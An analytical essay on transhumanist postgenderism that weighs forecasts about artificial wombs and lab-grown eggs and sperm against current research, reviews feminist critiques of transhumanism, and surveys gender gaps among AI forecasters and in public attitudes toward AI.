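In 2008 Dvorsky and Hughes expected tissue cloning and genetic engineering to provide "fully functional" breasts and sexual organs for transsexual people within two decades, or by 2028. Between 2005 and 2008 a team led by Anthony Atala had already implanted vaginas grown from the patients' own cells in four teenage girls born without a complete one, and in 2014 the team reported that the organs worked normally. Penises have been harder to grow. In 2025 another group restored erections in injured pigs with 3D-printed tissue, but nobody has grown a whole working penis for a person. With about a year left, the forecast will almost certainly fail as written.

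They also predicted that networks of tiny devices in the brain would let people feel a completely virtual body "perhaps in 40 years", or around 2048. Nobody has built such devices yet.

The paper gave no date for artificial wombs, and the machines now in development have a much more limited purpose. Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026) describes an Australian device that researchers are testing in sheep. It supplies oxygen through the umbilical cord, while the fetus's own heart pumps the blood. Matt Kemp, who leads the work, hopes to give very premature babies another three or four weeks of growth and says clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away.

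Three or four weeks is about a tenth of a pregnancy. Scientists can keep a human embryo alive in a dish until about two weeks after fertilisation, and the most premature babies who survive are born about twenty weeks after fertilisation. No machine can replace the womb for the eighteen weeks between, when the organs form. Even if Kemp's device succeeds on schedule, women will still have to carry every baby for at least half the usual time.

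Womb transplants, by contrast, already work. Eastern Eye's *First UK baby born via womb transplant from deceased donor* reported that surgeons had performed more than 100 worldwide, leading to over 70 births. The British mother, Grace Bell, was born without a working womb. Her surgeons will remove the transplanted womb when she has finished having children, so that she doesn't have to take anti-rejection drugs for life. The operation makes pregnancy possible for some women who otherwise could not become pregnant, which is almost the opposite of what Firestone wanted. Transgender women have been interested in it since at least 1931, when the Danish painter Lili Elbe died after an attempted transplant, but no one has reported a birth from a womb transplanted into a male body.

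### Eggs from men and sperm from women

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm matter more to the argument because they could separate parenthood from sex altogether. Lancaster University's *In Vitro Gametogenesis (IVG)*, a recorded discussion of the technique, mentions that it may one day be possible to make sperm from a female body and eggs from a male one. Dvorsky and Hughes thought in 2008 that same-sex couples would "soon" be able to have children this way.

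Scientists have made eggs from male cells in mice, but not sperm from female cells. Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers?* describes how Katsuhiko Hayashi's team turned stem cells from a male mouse into eggs. The resulting pups were healthy, but only seven were born from 630 embryos, a failure rate too high to be acceptable in people. Making sperm from female cells is harder because they lack the Y chromosome, which carries genes needed for sperm to develop.

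Research with human cells has moved quickly since 2025 but has not reached that stage. That year a team in Oregon placed the nuclei of human skin cells in donated eggs and made them discard half their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. About 9 percent of the resulting eggs grew into six-day embryos after fertilisation, and those embryos had chromosomal abnormalities. In July 2026 the start-up Conception announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. According to ThePrint's *California start-up claims it can turn stem cells into human egg cells* (2026), the company has not yet grown the eggs to maturity.

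A second company, Paterna Biosciences (2026), announced in May that it had grown human sperm outside the body and used them to make embryos. This is a smaller step towards postgenderism than it sounds. The Niche's *Have we reached the reproductive frontier of lab-grown sperm?* points out that Paterna starts from stem cells that already make sperm, so the method could help infertile men but not two women who want a child together. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, considers it too early to sell the method even to infertile men.

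Starting from ordinary cells takes longer. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which reprogrammed human cells, transplanted into mice, reached an early stage of sperm production but did not mature. Same-sex reproduction therefore looks like a real possibility for the coming decades. Few people would have said so in 1970, though the prediction that it would happen "soon" was wrong.

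### Male and female brains

The claim that social reform has reached a limit depends partly on differences between men's and women's brains. Dvorsky and Hughes write that men do better on some spatial tests and women on some verbal ones, and that men score about two points higher on a standard IQ test. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so even if the two-point figure is right, about 45 of every 100 women would score above the average man. The gap in mentally rotating shapes is larger, often about half a standard deviation, which would put about 31 of every 100 women above the average man. Gaps of this size could affect the ratio of men to women in a few occupations, but they could not explain why nearly all the people in some jobs are men.

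Scientists also disagree about what a male or female brain is. Daphna Joel and colleagues examined more than 1,400 brain scans in 2015 and found that most people had a mixture of features more common in men and features more common in women. Other researchers have replied that a computer analysis of all the features together can distinguish men's brains from women's more than 90 percent of the time. Both findings can be true, because many small differences may be enough to identify someone's sex but of very little use in predicting what that person can do.

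Abbott, who sympathises with postgenderism, distrusts the research itself and recommends Cordelia Fine's *Delusions of Gender* (2010) on its weaknesses. Abbott reasonably cautions that ideas about gender affect which questions scientists ask, how volunteers behave and how everyone interprets the results. The evidence Abbott gives that belief in inborn differences is self-fulfilling is weaker. It comes from "stereotype threat", the finding that women do worse on a test after being reminded of the stereotype about them, but a 2018 study of about 2,000 Dutch pupils did not find the effect.

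Dvorsky and Hughes concede that upbringing explains a lot and that much of the variation remains unexplained. But they need to know which differences are biological before drugs can remove them. For example, women suffer more depression than men, which could reflect brain chemistry, harder lives or both. A drug that relieves a woman's depression would be welcome whatever its cause, and it wouldn't make her less of a woman.

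The supposed limit has also kept moving. Women ran 12 Fortune 500 companies when the paper came out in 2008 and 55 in 2025. That is still only 11 percent, so the problem is not solved, but the number more than quadrupled in seventeen years without any change to people's brains.

### Would gender disappear with biological sex?

Childbearing is a more plausible biological limit, and economists have come close to testing what would happen if mothers did not bear their children. In most countries, women's earnings fall when they have children and men's do not. If pregnancy and birth were the main cause, adoptive mothers should lose much less than biological mothers. A 2021 study by Henrik Kleven and colleagues compared the two groups in Denmark and found that, in the long run, they lost about the same amount.

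An artificial womb would greatly benefit women by sparing them the pain and danger of pregnancy. It would probably not close the earnings gap between men and women, which seems to depend much more on who looks after the child. Firestone recognised this, and her plan would have changed child-rearing and work as well as birth. Dvorsky and Hughes kept her proposal for artificial wombs but said far less about the rest of her programme.

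The fourth step has a similar problem. Dvorsky and Hughes write that a post-biological species would be postgendered "by definition". Such a species would have no sex by definition, since sex is biological, but gender also consists of habits, memories and other people's expectations. An uploaded woman would remember her life as a woman. She might still think of herself as one, and her friends might still treat her as one. Dvorsky and Hughes partly admit this, adding that such a species may not be entirely postgendered in the imagination of male transhumanists.

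### Haraway's objection

Dvorsky and Hughes claim the biologist and feminist scholar Donna Haraway as "a postgender theorist". Her 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto" does call the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, a creature in a post-gender world. She hoped the image would free feminists from the idea of a natural female essence. But in *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?*, an interview with Gane (2006), she said she got "really nervous" when people made post-gender into a utopian project. She found the word meaningful in some ways, but said that in other ways gender was as fierce as ever. She also said that showing that people made a category doesn't make it go away or mean that it was "made up".

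Dvorsky misreads Haraway's manifesto in *Overcoming Gender*. He quotes a passage that describes human beings as components in a system that managers would control by statistics, and concludes that Haraway saw women's liberation in cybernetics. But when Gane read part of that passage to her in the same interview, she answered that it was "not so much what I want to be the case". She was describing a form of power that she thought feminists had to understand, and partly live inside, to resist it. Dvorsky had some reason to draw on Haraway, since she did see radical possibilities in the cyborg, but he left out that she also called it a military project.

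### Free choice and pressure

*Enhancement for All?* (DeBaets, 2011) is a feminist analysis of "democratic" transhumanism, the branch that Hughes represents. Like democratic transhumanists, Amy DeBaets supports bodily freedom and a social safety net. Most of her analysis is not directly about gender, and she does not discuss postgenderism by name, but three of her criticisms apply to it.

She objects first to Hughes's definition of a person, which follows John Locke, as a thinking being with reason. Men used that standard for centuries to deny women full standing, on the grounds that women had too little reason. She also thinks the definition leaves out the body, and writes that "in a very real sense, I am a body". This challenges the idea that a mind could discard its sex and remain unchanged, but it is compatible with altering the body, and many transgender people would give the same reason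 for wanting hormones or surgery.

Her second criticism is that transhumanists worry about coercion by governments but overlook coercion by employers, schools and insurers. For example, when Apple and Facebook began paying for employees to freeze their eggs around 2014, critics asked whether women would feel pressure to postpone having children. An employer that paid for artificial wombs might come to see pregnancy leave as a luxury, which would make pregnancy a harder choice for women even though they had gained an alternative.

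DeBaets's third concern is access. She compares a future life-extending drug to IVF, which mostly reaches people with money. If changing one's sexed traits were as expensive, only the rich could escape the disadvantages of gender. Abbott has a similar worry, noting that a fashion model could have a successful career as an androgynous figure while other queer and transgender people faced violence every day.

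### People who want to keep sexual difference

Some feminists do not want gender to end. Ecofeminists of the 1980s linked women's bodies to care for nature and saw reproductive technology as another form of male control. The philosopher Luce Irigaray argued that Western thought had presented a male subject as neutral, so a "genderless" person might still be conceived as a man. Postgenderists should take this seriously, because a society without pregnancy would fit existing workplaces, which men designed around their own lives.

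Bierdz (2024) objects in *A Poststructural, Feminist Critique of Posthuman Genderlessness in Haraway’s Cyborg* that gender harms people but also helps make them who they are, so removing it would be a kind of violence even if it also liberated them. This objection would apply to a campaign to take gender away from people who value it, but it is less clear why it should trouble someone who gives up a gender gladly.

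Many religious thinkers believe that God intended the difference between the sexes. In 2024 the Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita* called it the greatest possible difference between living beings and rejected attempts to deny it. Christians have not always agreed that it is permanent. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa thought that people would rise from the dead without a sex, but a few decades later Augustine insisted that women would rise as women, because their sex was natural and not a defect. For believers who side with Augustine, sexual difference is not a problem that postgenderists need to fix.

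The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon reached a similar view without appealing to religion. Cannon (2011), in *Is postgenderism desirable?*, replied to the paper's introduction that being a man or a woman brings opportunities as well as limits. A genderless person would also be limited, because they could not experience the world as a man or a woman does. Cannon added that if traditional roles had lost most of their benefits, people would give them up more readily than they do. Their resistance shows that many people value the roles, though some may defend them because they gain from someone else's disadvantage.

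Dvorsky and Hughes answer all of these critics by saying that they "do not call for the end of all gender traits, or universal androgyny", and that anyone who likes being a man or a woman could remain one. This is a good reply to the fear of uniformity, but it weakens their case for equality. They call the physical difference between the sexes the most basic power dynamic in society, because it lets men coerce women. If most men chose to stay larger and stronger, that difference would remain, and removing it would require overriding their choice.

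Better technology could make it easier to change one's body later, and make the change more complete, but no one can choose the body they are born with. By the paper's own account, genes and hormones shape both sex and gender identity before birth. A fetus cannot consent, so either nature or the parents must decide. The paper describes what has happened when parents decided. In the twentieth century, doctors advised many parents of babies with ambiguous genitals to have surgeons make them look clearly male or female. The operations often reduced sexual feeling, and some of the children grew up with a gender identity that did not match the sex chosen for them. Activists who had undergone these operations asked doctors to wait until children could decide for themselves.

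## How present gender roles enter scenarios of the future

Dvorsky and Hughes expect technology to free people from gender. Feminist critics of transhumanism have almost the opposite worry, that its scenarios carry today's gender roles into the future unnoticed. Hoyle (2024), in *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, argues that white, able-bodied men are still the standard human being in the future transhumanists imagine, and that this future is not genderless. She traces this through science fiction, product launches and the public images of Kurzweil and Elon Musk.

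### The mind above the body

The philosopher Francesca Ferrando argues that mind uploading repeats an old ranking of mind above body. Western thinkers long associated the mind with men and culture, and ranked these above the body, which they associated with women and nature. Aristotle, for example, thought that a father gave a child its form and a mother only its matter. Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky treated the body as something a mind could do without. Ferrando sees the same ranking in their view, with data in place of the mind and flesh as the part to overcome.

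The history is real, but it doesn't settle whether ideas about uploading are true, or show that people who want to upload themselves look down on women. They may want to leave their bodies because bodies fall ill and die. Rothblatt, a trans woman, hopes for software minds partly because they would make it pointless to sort people by sex.

Ferrando's argument is more useful for finding what a scenario may have left out. Moravec called future machines the children of our minds, who would seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". Ferrando points out that this picture of a family contains no empathy or care. Real parents and children often look after each other for decades, and a forecaster who started from this might have asked whether the machines would look after us. Ferrando also suggests that men who want to create artificial life may envy the womb. This suggestion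 is much less useful, because it is hard to think of anything such a man could do that would count against it.

Ferrando prefers the approach of Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor at the University of Reading. In 2002 surgeons connected a hundred electrodes to a nerve in Warwick's left arm. He used them to move a robotic arm in Reading while he was in New York, and later exchanged nerve signals with his wife, Irena, who had a simpler implant. Ferrando sees feminist potential in this work because it joins machines to the body instead of discarding it. But Warwick also predicted that humans, at least those who did not merge with machines, would become "a subspecies", so valuing the body does not prevent people from being ranked.

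### One standard human

A related complaint is that Kurzweil writes about "we" and "us" as if everyone were alike. Barr (2013), in *Creating Room For A Singularity of Our Own*, finds only two pages on gender among the more than 600 in *The Singularity Is Near*.

This affects his forecasts about medicine more than those about computers, which do not depend on who uses them. From 1977 to 1993, US guidelines kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. In 2013, some twenty years after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the US drug regulator halved the recommended dose for women because their bodies clear the drug more slowly. Anyone who predicts treatments for ageing with one standard body in mind could make a similar mistake.

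Barr prefers Sue Lange's novella *We, Robots* (2007), in which an upgrade lets robots feel pain and they begin to want human lives. The narrator, Avey, is a robot nursemaid with no sex, but readers have given Avey a gender. One reviewer called Avey "he", another switched from "it" to "she", and Barr uses "she" for convenience.

Ferrando expects people to do the same with real machines, and some experimental evidence supports this. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues had people take identical lessons from computers with recorded male or female voices. Participants thought a computer with a female voice taught them more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice more about technology. People could apply the same stereotypes to robots and uploaded minds.

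### Whose knowledge AI contains

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam argued that AI researchers had left out what women know. One of her examples was Cyc, a project whose staff tried to write down common sense by hand, one statement at a time. Adam objected that they treated their own beliefs as everyone's. Another example was Soar, a program based on a theory of problem solving that psychologists had developed largely by watching male students do logic and number puzzles. Neither approach could easily represent the practical skills involved in work that women have mostly done, such as calming a baby or washing a sick person, because those skills are hard to express as statements or puzzles.

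Language models learn from text by an enormous number of people, including many women, so a small team no longer decides what counts as common sense. The text is still unbalanced. Surveys suggest, for example, that women are at most about 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. Language models also have no physical experience of caring for a child, however much text about childcare they are trained on.

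Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers did well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy, such as seeing and handling objects. Ferrando mentions two explanations for the slow arrival of household robots. The technical one is that a home is full of objects with unpredictable shapes, while a factory robot repeats the same movements. The other is that engineers took little interest in women's work. The technical explanation is probably more important, because robots have also struggled to sew clothes, and manufacturers would pay a great deal for a machine that could.

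But Adam's point still applies to how people define human-level AI. The LEAP panel's forecast of about 2050 covered only the non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations. This excludes most nursing, cleaning and childcare, though it is a reasonable way to keep robotics out of the question. A system could meet this standard without being able to dress a toddler. AI Impacts, by contrast, asks about every task.

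### What cybernetics students pictured

Ferrando also asked people who might one day build such machines how they imagined them. Between November 2010 and January 2011, more than 100 students and researchers in Warwick's department at Reading answered a questionnaire. They ranged from first-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most were men, typically in their early twenties, and the largest ethnic group was white English. Ferrando analysed seven of the eleven questions.

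| Question | Answers | A reason someone gave |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cyborg he, she, it or none of these? | Mostly male or neutral | Not asked |
| Is a robot he, she, it or none of these? | Nobody said "she" | Not asked |
| Does gender have any role in producing AI? | Mixed | A machine needs a gender no more than a toaster does |
| Does it matter whether a man or a woman conceives a robot? | "No" slightly ahead, then "maybe", then "yes" | A fridge that throws beer to people is probably a man's invention |
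| Will gender be a significant category in the future? | Mixed | It will be obsolete once people redesign or abandon their bodies |
| Will AI benefit one sex more? | "I don't know", then men, then women | Women live longer, so they will need more care |
| Will race and ethnicity matter in developing AI? | Mixed | Robots will probably have American accents |

The other four questions were whether AI would change the balance between the sexes, whether AI courses should cover gender, whether any AI experiment could use gender differences, and why the respondent was interested in AI.

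The most striking result is that no respondent called the robot "she". If nobody in a random sample of 100 gives an answer, probably fewer than about 3 percent of the wider group would give it, so picturing a female robot was very unusual among people like these. But the respondents came from one department and were not a random sample of engineers. The result also cannot show whether men and women differ. If ten of the respondents were women and none of them said "she", as many as a quarter of women in similar departments might still have said it.

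Ferrando concludes that AI is developing under a mainly male imagination. Testing that would require a comparison group, such as nurses or history students. A small study by Ladwig and Ferstl, *What's in a name?*, gives a hint of how such a group might respond. Forty people, who thought they were taking part in market research, looked at pictures of humanoid robots and suggested names, which were overwhelmingly male. If the general public also thinks of robots as male, that idea did not come only from engineers, and hiring more women might not be enough to change it.

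Designers have often given a female identity to machines built to help people. Pearl, a robot nurse from Carnegie Mellon University, had one, and the researchers changed its lips and voice to study how people reacted. Apple gave its assistant Siri a female voice in the United States in 2011, and Amazon gave Alexa one in 2014. These choices roughly match the present division of work between women and men.

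### Men and women among the ems

Hanson's *The Age of Em* carries the present forward more literally than any other scenario, because its whole workforce consists of copies of today's or tomorrow's people. Joseph Gelfer reviewed it for the Good Men Project, a website about men's lives. He understood Hanson to predict a mostly male workforce, because employers would choose to copy competitive workaholics. He objected that Hanson assumed ever faster change in technology and population but not in attitudes to gender. Gelfer wrote that those attitudes had changed so much in fifty years that the first people scanned would probably think very differently from people today.

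Hanson replied in a blog post, *Future Gender Is Far*, that he had not predicted more men, nor said that employers would select competitive people or that ems would work alone. He quoted his book's section on gender imbalance, where he wrote that it is hard to predict which sex will be more in demand, but that "one gender might end up supplying proportionally more workers than the other". He complained that Gelfer had offered no argument against this except a general trend for everything to get better. He also suspected Gelfer of misreading the book in whatever way made it less pleasant.

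Hanson is right about what the book predicts. The sentence he quoted leaves the direction open, and his chapter summary describes the demand for men and women as only "modestly unequal". The summaries do say that ems would be workaholics and early risers, as Gelfer reported, but they also say that ems would tend to be agreeable, a trait on which women score higher on average, and that employers would usually copy whole teams together. Gelfer, the critic, seems to have relied on a present-day stereotype to infer "male" from "workaholic", and so to have carried today's gender roles into the future.

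However, the imbalance could be much larger than "modest", because choosing very few people from a large population can turn a small average difference into a large one. Suppose employers copy the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people, and productivity follows a bell curve for each sex, with one sex averaging a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The difference would be hard to see in ordinary life, since about 42% of the lower-scoring sex would still score above the other sex's average. But among the top 1,000, the higher-scoring sex would outnumber the other by about three to one. Bell curves are unreliable at such extremes, and nobody knows which sex, if either, would have the advantage in em jobs.

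Hanson suggests that couples could cope with a modest imbalance in the demand for male and female workers. If employers wanted more work from men, a man could run faster than his partner or make more short-lived copies of himself. There could then be as many women as men, even though men did more of the work. But a man who always ran twice as fast as his partner would experience two years for each of hers. The suggestion works best if most couples are a man and a woman, though Gelfer notes that Hanson considers greater acceptance of other sexual orientations as another way to cope.

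Gelfer's appeal to exponential change is weak because attitudes to gender have no unit of measurement, so nobody can say whether they are changing exponentially. Some related trends have also stalled, such as the share of American women in the labour force, which stopped rising around 2000. Hanson's own scenario also includes some change, because most working ems would have lived for fifty years or more, and he thinks differences between the sexes weaken with age.

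Gelfer is right, though, that it matters when the first people are scanned. Human attitudes change partly because older people die and younger ones grow up with different ideas. Hanson expects em children to be rare, and thinks nobody could redesign an em's mind much. A typical em would experience the em era as a thousand years or more. The attitudes of the first thousand or so people scanned could therefore last far longer than those of any human generation.

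### Who makes the predictions

Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were all men, and so were the company leaders who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. Counts of the wider groups behind the forecasts are scattered and mostly old:

| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| Keynote speakers at Global Future 2045, a 2013 conference on human evolution and technology | 2 of 34, or 6 percent |
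| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 | 18 percent |
| Participants in the forecasting tournament that produced the first "superforecasters" | 17 percent |

The first figure comes from Barr, the second from the company Element AI, and the third from Barbara Mellers and colleagues. The speakers at one conference are weak evidence about a whole movement. Hoyle describes attendees at transhumanist conferences as mostly white, middle-aged men. She had planned to record their gender, race and age at events in the United States, but the pandemic stopped her from going.

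Women have had more influence on forecasting than these shares suggest. Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts surveys, which supply many of the dates people quote. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her median date for such a system was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Other forecasters used her model widely, and her dates were close to those from mostly male groups.

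### Do men and women expect different things from AI?

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that men were consistently more positive about AI than women. Of the whole sample, 77 percent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the risks, so many people were both. The participants were volunteers from an online panel and probably knew AI better than most people, since about 93 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. But because so many had used one, the difference between men and women is unlikely to come only from women who have never tried AI.

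Women also use AI less than men. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed government surveys of 9,172 British adults from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about its effects on mental health or the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among some young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, though dividing a sample this finely leaves few people in each group.

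Stephany and Duszynski argue that women who hold back from using AI may be responding sensibly to real harms, and don't necessarily lack skill or confidence. That is plausible, but their data cannot show that worry keeps women away from AI. The surveys covered different people each year, and people who rarely use AI may worry more because they know it mainly from the news.

The gender gap in attitudes toward AI seems to persist among experts. In a survey of American AI experts that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. An expert panel with more women might therefore give a gloomier picture of life with advanced AI.

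None of these findings shows that women expect human-level AI earlier or later than men do, and people who worry about AI could hold either view. Yudkowsky fears superintelligence because he thinks companies could build it, while other critics worry about the harm that unreliable systems do now and doubt that superintelligence is near.

The make-up of a panel can affect the dates it predicts. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it to take about 74. The shortage of women would matter a great deal if men and women differed that much, but not if the difference were smaller. Suppose women are 15 percent of a panel and give dates ten years later than men, on average. Giving women and men equal weight would move the panel's average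 by three and a half years. By comparison, asking about occupations instead of tasks has moved the median by more than fifty years in the AI Impacts surveys.
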